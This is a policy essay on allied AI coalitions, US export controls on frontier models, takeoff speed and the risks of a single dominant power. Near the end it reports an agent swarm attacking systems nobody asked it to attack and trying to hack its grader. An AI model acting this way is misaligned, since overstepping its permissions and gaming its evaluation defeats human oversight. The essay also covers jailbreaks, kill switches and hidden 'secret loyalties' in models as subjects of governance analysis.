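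A modern agreement could avoid some of Britain's mistakes. The allies could insist on a public treaty and an American law to put it into effect, so that Congress could not break the promise by accident, though it could still choose to repeal the law. Allies today also control more of the AI supply chain than Britain did of the uranium supply, which gives them a stronger bargaining position if they use it in time.

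### Would technical guarantees hold?

Kill switches and split model weights would make a seizure harder, but they probably would not stop a host that had prepared for one. The host would control the buildings on its soil and could choose when to act. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, so it could train a successor elsewhere even if allies destroyed every chip the project owned.

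An ally that used a kill switch would also lose its own access to AGI. And it might have to decide on weak evidence, because a takeover could begin with small violations that Washington could explain away. If the ally waited for certainty, the United States might copy the model first.

The switches could still help by delaying the host. If rebuilding the project took six months, allies could use that time to stop chip deliveries and bargain, and a host with China close behind might not want to lose half a year. Abecassis and colleagues note that better hardware security could make it much harder for a data centre's owner to exploit physical access. For now, allies would be safer if they also kept a working copy of the model and enough chips of their own to run it.

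### The Fable restriction of June 2026

Anthropic had just released two models when the US government intervened. Fable 5 was available to the public, but Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners because it was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. In early June, the European Union had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

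On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

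Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The method Anthropic had heard about involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

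The restrictions lasted 18 days. In late June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) described. DW reported that a small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

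Allies waited longer for Mythos 5, the model most useful for national cyber defence, than for Fable 5, the public model. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access beyond selected American organisations, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### How the allies and companies reacted

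The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the United States had begun to weaponise AI against its traditional allies.

President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called the restriction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He urged the United States not to keep the best models to itself and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment.

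Other Europeans were more conciliatory. The National (2026) reported that they were expected to avoid the dispute between Trump and Anthropic and ask for recognition as trusted partners. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said both sides would benefit if Europe used the best models. Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models for cyber defence. Macron expected progress within weeks.

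At the summit, the heads of the AI companies argued for closer cooperation among democracies. Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reported that he proposed shared access to frontier models, a trade framework for chips that excluded China, and joint responses to AI risks. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body under American leadership. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum on testing and risk, and told the governments not to leave the decisions to companies like his.

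The meeting produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Within a week of the restriction, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift it. The German Marshall Fund also reports that cooperation between European and American cyber specialists remained strong.

The episode is weak evidence that allied pressure works, because Washington lifted the controls after Anthropic had agreed to new security measures, and Macron's warning about lost customers was a mild threat. It is strong evidence, however, that an ally can lose access quickly. An order like this one would have locked the British and Canadian researchers and their governments out of a joint project in a single evening. It would also have applied to the American companies' most loyal foreign customers,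 since this one made no exception for allies.

### Mutual dependence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, warns that a supplier can revoke access to its models immediately. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI and middle powers, replies that mutual dependence is the remedy, because the United States has a reason to keep supplying an ally that provides something it needs and cannot replace. A month before the Fable order, Leicht predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon become "scarce and selective".

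*Challenges to Chokepoints* calls the pursuit of mutual dependence a "chokepoint" strategy, in which a country tries to make itself indispensable to others' AI. The alternative is a "full stack" strategy, in which the country builds its own AI from the chips up. A country that builds data centres at home would still depend on others, because it needs foreign chips and maintenance, and its models would trail the American and Chinese leaders.

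Leicht's remedy is sound as long as the two sides can hurt each other at roughly the same speed, but at present they cannot. Washington can switch off a model within hours, while a halt in deliveries of Dutch machines might take months or years to reduce American computing power. An ally whose hospitals, banks or armed forces relied on an American model would feel the pressure before the United States did. It could narrow the gap by stockpiling chips and keeping a weaker model as a backup.

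Europe has begun to reduce its dependence on American systems in the most sensitive areas. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French firm. The German Marshall Fund expects Europeans to move national security data to their own systems while businesses keep using American ones. The Fund thinks Europe cannot become completely independent, and proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they lead to another sudden cut-off.

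### A project without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues propose that bridge powers, meaning capable countries other than the United States and China, build frontier AI together. These countries would spread the work over a few core sites, share costs and licences, and concentrate on making AI reliable enough for governments and sensitive industries. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is among the 29 co-authors.

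Compute is the main obstacle. Using Epoch AI's database of large clusters, the blueprint counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The database is incomplete, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. The six countries had about 7% as much compute as the United States and about a third as much as China. If their compute stayed fixed while algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would need about 17 months to match what the United States could do at the start.

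They could still train a strong model. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 79,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 37 days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less compute than that. Splitting the run among countries might double the time, judging by the small experiment Belfield cites. But the members would need far more compute to experiment, serve their users and train a successor.

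The European Union plans five AI "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, by 2027. Together they would have over six times as many chips as the blueprint counts in the six countries. But the blueprint says that, in practice, getting enough compute means getting American chips. Washington could delay or refuse the export licences, and would have more reason to do so if it considered the project a rival.

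The blueprint is more optimistic about talent. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, drawn from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning", come from or currently work in a country other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who left home decades ago and built their careers in California, as well as people from countries that might not join. A long record of citations is also a poor guide to who can run a huge training project today. The figure counts researchers who might have a personal reason to return, without estimating how many would.

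Its projections for the cost of staying at the frontier look affordable:

| Cost of one project | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These are costs for one training run and one cluster, not a laboratory's yearly budget. They extend past trends, a method the memo warns is unreliable. In an interview with Reed, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is more than the nearly $100 billion the blueprint expected China to invest in AI infrastructure in 2025, but well below the American figure of over $300 billion.

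Leicht favours such a project, but *The Future’s Not Set* interprets his essay on the Fable controls as concluding that it will not happen. The project would need political will that Western governments have not shown since the Second World War, and members would have to resist American pressure to leave. Leicht's critic worries that this conclusion encourages governments to do nothing and accept dependence indefinitely.

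A bridge-power project would therefore be unlikely to become a third pole. It could not match the leading American models for long on so little compute, and most of its members would still rely on American chips and protection. A third pole would be more plausible if algorithms mattered much more than chips, or if the members were willing to pay for their own defence as well as their own AI.

The project could give the allies bargaining power even if it never reached the frontier. With a model several months behind, they would be hurt less by a sudden cut-off, and Washington would gain less by threatening one. Belfield points out that a rival allied project would also divert chips, talent and energy from the American effort and so reduce its lead over China. He considers this a second-best option for the allies, who would strongly prefer to join the United States, but thinks it could help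 them get better terms.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, suggested a similar goal at the G7 summit, which was for the democracies to produce both the most capable and the second most capable AI in the world. If the allies wanted to use such a project as leverage with Washington, they would have to start negotiating well before it was ready, because Washington may no longer need their help by the time they have their own frontier model.

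## Could a coalition's lead turn into a single dominant power?

A coalition could become the world's single dominant power if AI research sped up so much that a lead of months became one of many years, and nobody stopped the coalition in time. At today's pace, a 12-month lead would probably not be enough, because China would reach the same level a year later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a slower route, in which democracies use a smaller lead to win over other countries until their rivals accept terms. Either way, power might end up with the United States or a small group inside it, rather than the coalition as a whole.

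### From the first AGI to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government even if nobody had planned it. The project's governing board is the obvious candidate to decide which rules and values to train into the AGI, and this would give it the final say over the AGI and any systems the AGI built. If superintelligence followed quickly, the board might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It could still give power back, for instance by handing the model weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. Forethought calls these examples speculative and assumes people will be able to make the AGI do what they want.

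Applied to an allied coalition, the argument has five steps:

| Step | What it needs | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition leads | More compute or better algorithms than China | Smuggling, distillation, theft, or delays inside the coalition |
| AI research speeds itself up | AI that can do most of an AI researcher's work | Too few chips for experiments, or new ideas that become harder to find |
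| The lead widens | Chinese research that stays slow in the meantime | China copies the methods or soon automates its own research |
| Better AI becomes economic and military dominance | Factories, energy and armed forces that can use what the AI designs | Slow construction, countermeasures, or nuclear deterrence |
| Nobody stops the coalition in time | Rivals that notice too late or have no strong threat | War, embargoes, sabotage, or resistance from members |

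If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps had happened, the whole sequence would have only a 33% chance. Speed affects most of the steps. Forethought thinks the result depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help. An intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would need only the chips the project already had, while one that also needed new chips and factories would give suppliers time to notice and demand a share.

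### How takeoff speed changes a 12-month lead

Suppose the coalition is 12 months ahead when its AI takes over most of its research. From then on, the coalition works *m* times as fast as AI developers do today, while China continues at today's pace. After 12 months, China reaches the point where the coalition started, and the coalition has made *m* years of progress, measured at today's pace. More generally, a lead of *L* years grows into a gap of *m* × *L* years of progress.

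| Speed of the coalition's research | Gap after 12 months | Difference in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1 year of progress | 6 times |
| Twice today's pace | 2 years | 36 times |
| A year of progress every month | 12 years | about 2 billion times |

The last column assumes that each year of progress makes algorithms six times more efficient. A two-billion-fold gain is hard to believe, because research would probably run into limits first. But even the 100,000-fold gain in Forethought's fastest scenario amounts to more than six years of progress at today's pace.

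In the slowest case, China stays a year behind the coalition. This lead is valuable, but China can study the coalition's products and prepare for what is coming. In the fastest case, the coalition completes 12 years of progress before China can automate its own research.

The gap lasts only if the coalition's research stays this fast. If the burst ended after three months, the coalition would be three years and nine months ahead. China would begin its own burst nine months later and, if that burst were equally fast, would cut the gap back to 12 months within three more months. The coalition would therefore have about nine months to turn its full advantage into permanent dominance.

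A smaller lead could also matter in a fast takeoff. Judging by public models, the United States was only three months ahead in December 2026. If it had the same lead when its research reached a year of progress each month, the gap would grow to three years before Chinese research sped up too.

The speed-up has begun, though it is still far from a year of progress each month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is closest to the middle row of the table. That row assumes that only the coalition speeds up, but Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research.

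Automated research might also make secrets easier to keep. A LessWrong reader, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human would know enough to give the secrets away. The reader thinks a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then let even a small country outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This would only work if the coalition kept its best models to itself, since selling access would allow distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the outputs.

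### Turning better AI into economic dominance

A coalition might not need force to become dominant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a leader could simply grow until every other economy was negligible. Countries today grow at roughly steady rates, so their relative sizes change slowly. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more AI workers. Growth would then accelerate, and a larger economy would accelerate sooner. Forethought describes this with the equation

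Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Take one bloc with 60% of world output and another with 40%, with no trade or copying between them. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it produces 86% of the total, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold, it produces 98%.

Allies make the biggest difference to this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. Forethought thinks the United States alone might pass half of world output after building AGI, but the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

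The coalition would still have to stop China from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious objection. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting inventions that other countries had paid to develop. To keep China from doing this again, coalition governments would have to block profitable sales of AI services, robots and machines. Companies competing for customers would resist, and coalition members would be poorer in the short run. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

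Earlier technological leads disappeared in this way. A short article from RAND, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, recalls that Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors as others imitated them. The full report asks when AI would be different. In it, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leader and a follower over 20 years, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, use of AI, hardware and income. In simplified form, the technology gap *x*, on a logarithmic scale, changes as follows:

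dx/dt = λx + βz

Here *z* is the gap in how widely each side uses AI, and β measures how much a country learns from using it. If nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves in about 2.3 years when λ is −0.3 and doubles every 1.4 years when λ is +0.5. Sytsma treats any positive λ as an intelligence explosion, because a technology gap then makes itself larger.

He ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two sides tended to converge in only 20 to 24% of them, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more extreme. With a three-month head start, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 46% of the runs, depending on how quickly investment could move. With a 24-month head start, it reached that level in 58 to 62%.

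These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose to test, so they are not real-world probabilities. He drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs included an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Whether an explosion occurred therefore mattered far more than whether the leader began three months or two years ahead.

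Even with an explosion, the income gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, much slower than the takeover that Forethought imagines. But a follower that waited had little chance of preventing that gap. Sytsma simulated a strong effort to restrict the leader's technology and hardware that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The effort prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an explosion but only 12% of cases with one. The model leaves out war, alliances and AI that escapes control, and Sytsma warns that economic dominance of this kind does not imply the power to coerce.

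### Turning better AI into military dominance

Aschenbrenner bases his military argument on the Gulf War of 1991. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and lost to forces with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence could produce decades of military progress very quickly.

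Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), suggests that a much smaller gap could be decisive. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. He reasons that a data centre might soon do the work of 100 million geniuses, and a government could assign ten million of them each to military strategy, weapons research and making drones.

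In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) replies that a better model does not produce drones by itself. Someone has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the battlefield. A country could have the best model while its rival used AI in more factories and vehicles. He wants anyone who predicts domination to name the specific capability and say whether it works reliably, whether the other side can counter it and how long the advantage will last.

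A fast takeoff strengthens this objection in one respect. If the coalition made a year of progress each month, its 12-month lead would grow into Amodei's three-year gap in just over two months. Nobody could build and equip an army in that time unless AI also made factories enormously faster, so the coalition might have designs for overwhelming weapons long before it had built them.

Cyberattacks are the main exception because they need almost no manufacturing. Anthropic expects governments to deploy new abilities in hacking, targeting and drone swarm control within weeks. A coalition with a short lead could therefore gain a large advantage in cyberspace while its other forces stayed much the same. It would also have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent to become the single dominant power.

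### What the coalition changes at each speed

A government can usually stop a private company that is becoming too powerful, because it can monitor the company and take it over by force. Nobody has that authority over a government project. Only other countries could restrain it, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking components. Forethought points out that a coalition leaves fewer outsiders able to do so.

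By joining the coalition, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would give up the ability to demand a share in return for chipmaking machines and memory chips. For influence, they would rely instead on votes, kill switches and American goodwill. Their membership would make a single dominant power more likely, and some of the countries best able to restrain that power would be part of it.

At today's pace, China would have years to build its own chip industry, so the coalition would need Dutch, Japanese and South Korean export restrictions to hold throughout that time. It would also need allied markets and factories to keep its economy larger than the rest of the world's. A change of government in one important member could undo much of this cooperation.

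In a fast takeoff, the project might pass through the decisive period with the chips it already had. New deliveries would then matter less, but a small addition to the lead would matter much more. The six weeks that allied data centres might add would bring six weeks of progress at today's pace, but 18 months of progress if a year of progress took a month. At that faster pace, members that took a month to agree on the next training run would forgo a year of progress.

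Excluded countries would also have stronger reasons to act early. Forethought expects the prospect of a world government to make them more willing to steal model weights, neglect safety or attack data centres. It therefore recommends that the project offer them large benefits and credibly assure them that it will respect their sovereignty, but give authoritarian governments little formal power.

### The entente strategy

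Amodei described a slower route, which does not depend on an intelligence explosion, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the essay at length in *The Hopium Wars*. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s.

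As more countries joined the coalition, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to "give up competing with democracies" and accept the benefits than to face a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the American-led world at the end of the Cold War. Tegmark objects that the strategy would instead push both sides to race towards AI that neither can control.

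The strategy relies on bargaining with other countries, so its success depends on what China can offer them. If Chinese models are nearly as good and much cheaper, a government can refuse the coalition's terms and lose little. The coalition also needs its military superiority to last long enough for isolation to hurt China. China has a large domestic economy and a nuclear arsenal, and might prefer many years of isolation to terms that threatened the Communist Party's rule.

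In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that whether the world has one dominant power or two depends on China's access to chips. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many, the world would be bipolar, though the balance might not last because China could devote more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not, the United States and its allies would have such AI alone, at least for a time. He was unsure whether their advantage would last, but thought it might because AI could help build better AI.

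Neither a single dominant power nor a two-sided race had clearly emerged by December 2026. China had far less computing power than the United States, yet its best open-weight model was only about three months behind. A country's chip count is therefore a poor guide to whether it can stay close.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, presents two possible results of American policy. In the scenario Anthropic favours, the United States and its allies block chip smuggling, close the loophole for rented chips and curb distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not reach comparable abilities until 2029 or 2030. Other countries adopt American AI, which makes the coalition more attractive to join, and its growth strengthens the lead. The United States gains leverage over Beijing on trade and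 AI safety.

In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its models faster across its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres in poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there even though its AI is slightly worse.

Anthropic expects countries to keep competing over the quality of their models, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval, with no finish line at which one side has won. A country with weaker models could still come out ahead if it used them better. Anthropic's goal is more modest than an "eternal 1991", since China still has advanced AI in its favoured scenario and the coalition has to keep working to stay in front. But Anthropic also expects the coalition's lead to keep growing, and a lead that grew without limit would end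 the contest in practice.

Anthropic's best case, a lead of 12 to 24 months, would also be shorter than the three-year gap in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen. It would produce the overwhelming superiority he describes only if research sped up while the coalition was ahead.

### From isolation to membership

Amodei's June essay puts more emphasis on how countries could join. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another with AI. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and admit others that met its standards, "ideally" until the whole world had joined. Staying out would become less and less attractive.

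If every country joined, the coalition would be close to a universal order, though its founders would have written the rules. To join, China would have to give up AI surveillance and repression, which the Communist Party might regard as giving up power. If China refused, Amodei would expect the coalition to contain and outcompete it. His plan could therefore lead to either one pole or two, depending largely on whether Beijing chose to join.

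By the autumn, Amodei wanted to use part of the lead to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for limits on AI progress within democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei still wanted Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking tools from China.

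*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. A coalition that adopted these limits would give up the fastest way to turn its lead into dominance. It would also use up its lead as it slowed, unless China slowed down too, because a country that delays for 12 months to make its AI safe can no longer use those months to stay ahead.

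### Who would hold the power?

Forethought argues that if one project is going to govern the world, several democracies should control it, because the others could oppose a member government that became authoritarian. It also argues that, measured by how many people the project would represent, avoiding a dictatorship matters far more than including every country. Replacing one dictator with a coalition of 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while expanding the coalition to all eight billion people multiplies it by 80.

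The argument assumes that the members stay democratic and that their votes count. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was still 31%. Forethought proposes fixing each country's voting power in advance, because otherwise a member could create huge numbers of digital citizens after AGI and outvote the rest.

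In Forethought's 2024 analysis of a single Western project, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar are more worried about what happens inside the leading country. They argue that if all the Western projects merged, no rival laboratory would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project could also keep its best models for itself, because it would not need to sell them to keep up with competitors. And it would work more closely with the US government, because a president can supervise one project more easily than five.

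These conditions would make a coup easier because a few people could give the AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards their own interests, with less risk of being caught. If growth were explosive enough, whoever took over the US government in this way might go on to control the world. Davidson and Hadshar think merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain. They could change their minds if safeguards improved, or if evidence showed that several projects could not protect their model weights.

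Forethought prefers a joint project to one that a single government controls, while Davidson and Hadshar prefer several projects to one. Both could be right, in which case an allied project would be safer than an American national project but more dangerous than several well-regulated companies. Davidson and Hadshar mostly use "Western" to mean American, so they say little about whether allied governments could prevent a coup. Allies could do so only if they had their own experts inside the project and could examine the model, because a vote on the governing board would not help them find a loyalty that the builders had hidden in the model.

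A supply-chain bloc avoids some of this danger because its companies keep competing. To preserve that competition even if one laboratory pulls ahead, Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If all the progress came from algorithms that improved sixfold a year, rivals would be at most about 15 months behind. In a takeoff with a year of that progress each month, they would be at most about 39 days behind. The rule would limit the leader's advantage however fast AI improved, but each sale would also create another copy of the weights that China could steal.

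AI companies could also be a danger. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei ranked them just after authoritarian governments among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power. In his June essay, he says that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and calls for checks on both.

Forethought estimates that to outgrow the world, a company would first have to monopolise advanced AI, then own more physical capital than everyone else, who together hold about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and doubled them every month would pass that figure in nine months. Forethought at first thought this unlikely, but now considers it more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first. The government would have strong reasons to intervene well before the company reached that point.

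The American government has described its aim as "American AI dominance" rather than allied control. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which asks whether AI will separate rich countries from poor ones as the Industrial Revolution did, says the Trump administration is preparing the way for that dominance, partly by exporting American technology.

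## Would leaving China out make both sides race harder?

Leaving China out would probably make both sides race harder unless the coalition used its lead to slow down. A longer lead would give members time to make their AI safe, but an openly exclusive coalition would give Beijing more reason to hurry. China was already trying to catch up before the broad American chip controls of October 2022, so it is hard to tell how much the controls added to its effort. It is clearer how American companies have used their lead. By December 2026, Anthropic had announced one delay of about six weeks and a two-week wait for each new frontier model.

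### How a lead could calm the race or intensify it

A company with a rival close behind may lose first place if it stops to repair a dangerous model. With a 12-month lead, it could stop for six months and still be ahead. Anthropic uses this reasoning to argue for tighter chip controls. It hopes that by 2028 democracies will be far enough ahead to escape a "neck-and-neck race" with China.

But the coalition would gain much of that lead by keeping chips from China, and Chinese leaders would know it. They could respond by spending more, merging their laboratories or testing their models less. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a "closing window". If so, the lead that gave the coalition more time for safety work would also make China less patient with such work.

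A small increase in China's pace could cancel some of the coalition's gains. An 11-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 16 months if China's compute stays fixed, and allied data centres would add about six weeks. China could cancel those six weeks by making progress 9% faster. It would have to go more than 50% faster to cancel the nine months that four American laboratories might gain by merging. Pooling data centres is therefore not worth doing if it would provoke China much, but a merger might still lengthen the lead even if China responded strongly.

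### What merging the Western projects would do

Davidson and Hadshar made the most careful list of these effects in their 2024 analysis of a single Western project. They assume that the United States has less reason to race when its lead is longer, so most of the effects work by lengthening or shortening that lead.

| Effect of merging | Racing between the US and China |
|---|---|
| One project combines the compute of all the Western ones | Less, because the US lead grows |
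| China merges its own projects in response | More, because the US lead stays the same or shrinks |
| Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas slow the project | More, because the US lead shrinks |
| China tries to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan | More, because the US lead shrinks |
| Politicians justify the project as a way to beat China | More, because a pause becomes harder to defend |
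| Thieves find the model weights harder to steal | Less, because the US lead is more secure |
| China tries harder to steal them | More, because the US lead is less secure |

More of the effects point towards racing, but nobody knows how large each one is. Davidson and Hadshar call the overall effect unclear, but their best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would speed up its own work and try harder to steal the weights. For the same reasons, they doubt that merging would make the United States much more likely to reach AGI first.

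Even if everything else went well and the project had a year's lead, a government that had spent huge sums to beat China might find it hard to explain a six-month stop to voters. Political pressure could then prevent the project from using its lead to be careful.

Davidson and Hadshar say they could be wrong about racing if China lacked the compute to compete, or if the Americans were unusually efficient at merging their projects. China's small output of AI chips is evidence that it lacks the compute. The three-month gap between the best public American and Chinese models is evidence against this, since Chinese laboratories have so far stayed close with far fewer chips.

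The effect on theft of model weights is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and closer help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and might start before its defences were ready. A very large project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-guarded project and would have the strongest motive. Their analysis is mainly about American projects, and an allied project would also have foreign staff and perhaps foreign data centres to protect.

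Merging would also end the race between Western companies, but Davidson and Hadshar think this might help less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Davidson and Hadshar take this view partly because they think the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe is fairly low, under 10%. Someone who thought it was much higher would worry more about racing and less about concentration of power, which is their main concern.

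A supply-chain bloc such as Pax Silica lacks the main safety benefit of a merger, because its companies keep racing one another. It can still anger China by withholding chips. But if its members enforce the controls, withholding chips contributes more to their lead over China than pooling chips would.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark thinks a longer lead would not help. In *The Hopium Wars*, he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. If the United States built an uncontrollable AGI a year before China did, its lead would affect only where the disaster began. Tegmark also thinks a Western entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety.

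The argument depends on the premise that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark points out that expert forecasts of AGI have shortened from decades to years, while research on control has proved harder than many people expected. He argues that most of that research trains language models not to say harmful things, which does not show that their goals are harmless. He adds that the leading companies devote far fewer resources to control than to making AI more capable.

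Events in 2026 gave his premise some support. Amodei's September essay described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. But he thinks the problem is solvable. Today's models can act on their own and sometimes deceive people, so researchers can study those faults directly, which they could not do in 2023. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger, while Tegmark is prepared to wait a couple of decades.

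People who fear lasting authoritarian rule reply that losing the race could be as bad as losing control of AI. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* considers this the central disagreement. The reader guesses that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Anyone who held those estimates would probably accept some extra risk of an accident to keep China from winning.

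Another reader noticed that the two dangers are connected, because human dictators can rule through AI only if humans control it:

P(authoritarian rule) = P(authoritarian rule | control) × P(control)

The chance of lasting rule by human dictators cannot be higher than the chance that humans keep control of AI, whether that is 10% or 90%. So two people can agree that controllable AI would greatly help dictators and still disagree about racing, because one of them doubts that anyone will control it.

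Amodei also argues, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. On this view, the United States cannot escape a suicide race by dropping out alone. This is a strong argument against a one-sided halt but a weaker one against Tegmark, who wants both countries to adopt safety standards that would keep AGI off the market until its makers could control it. Tegmark also told his critics that even someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it.

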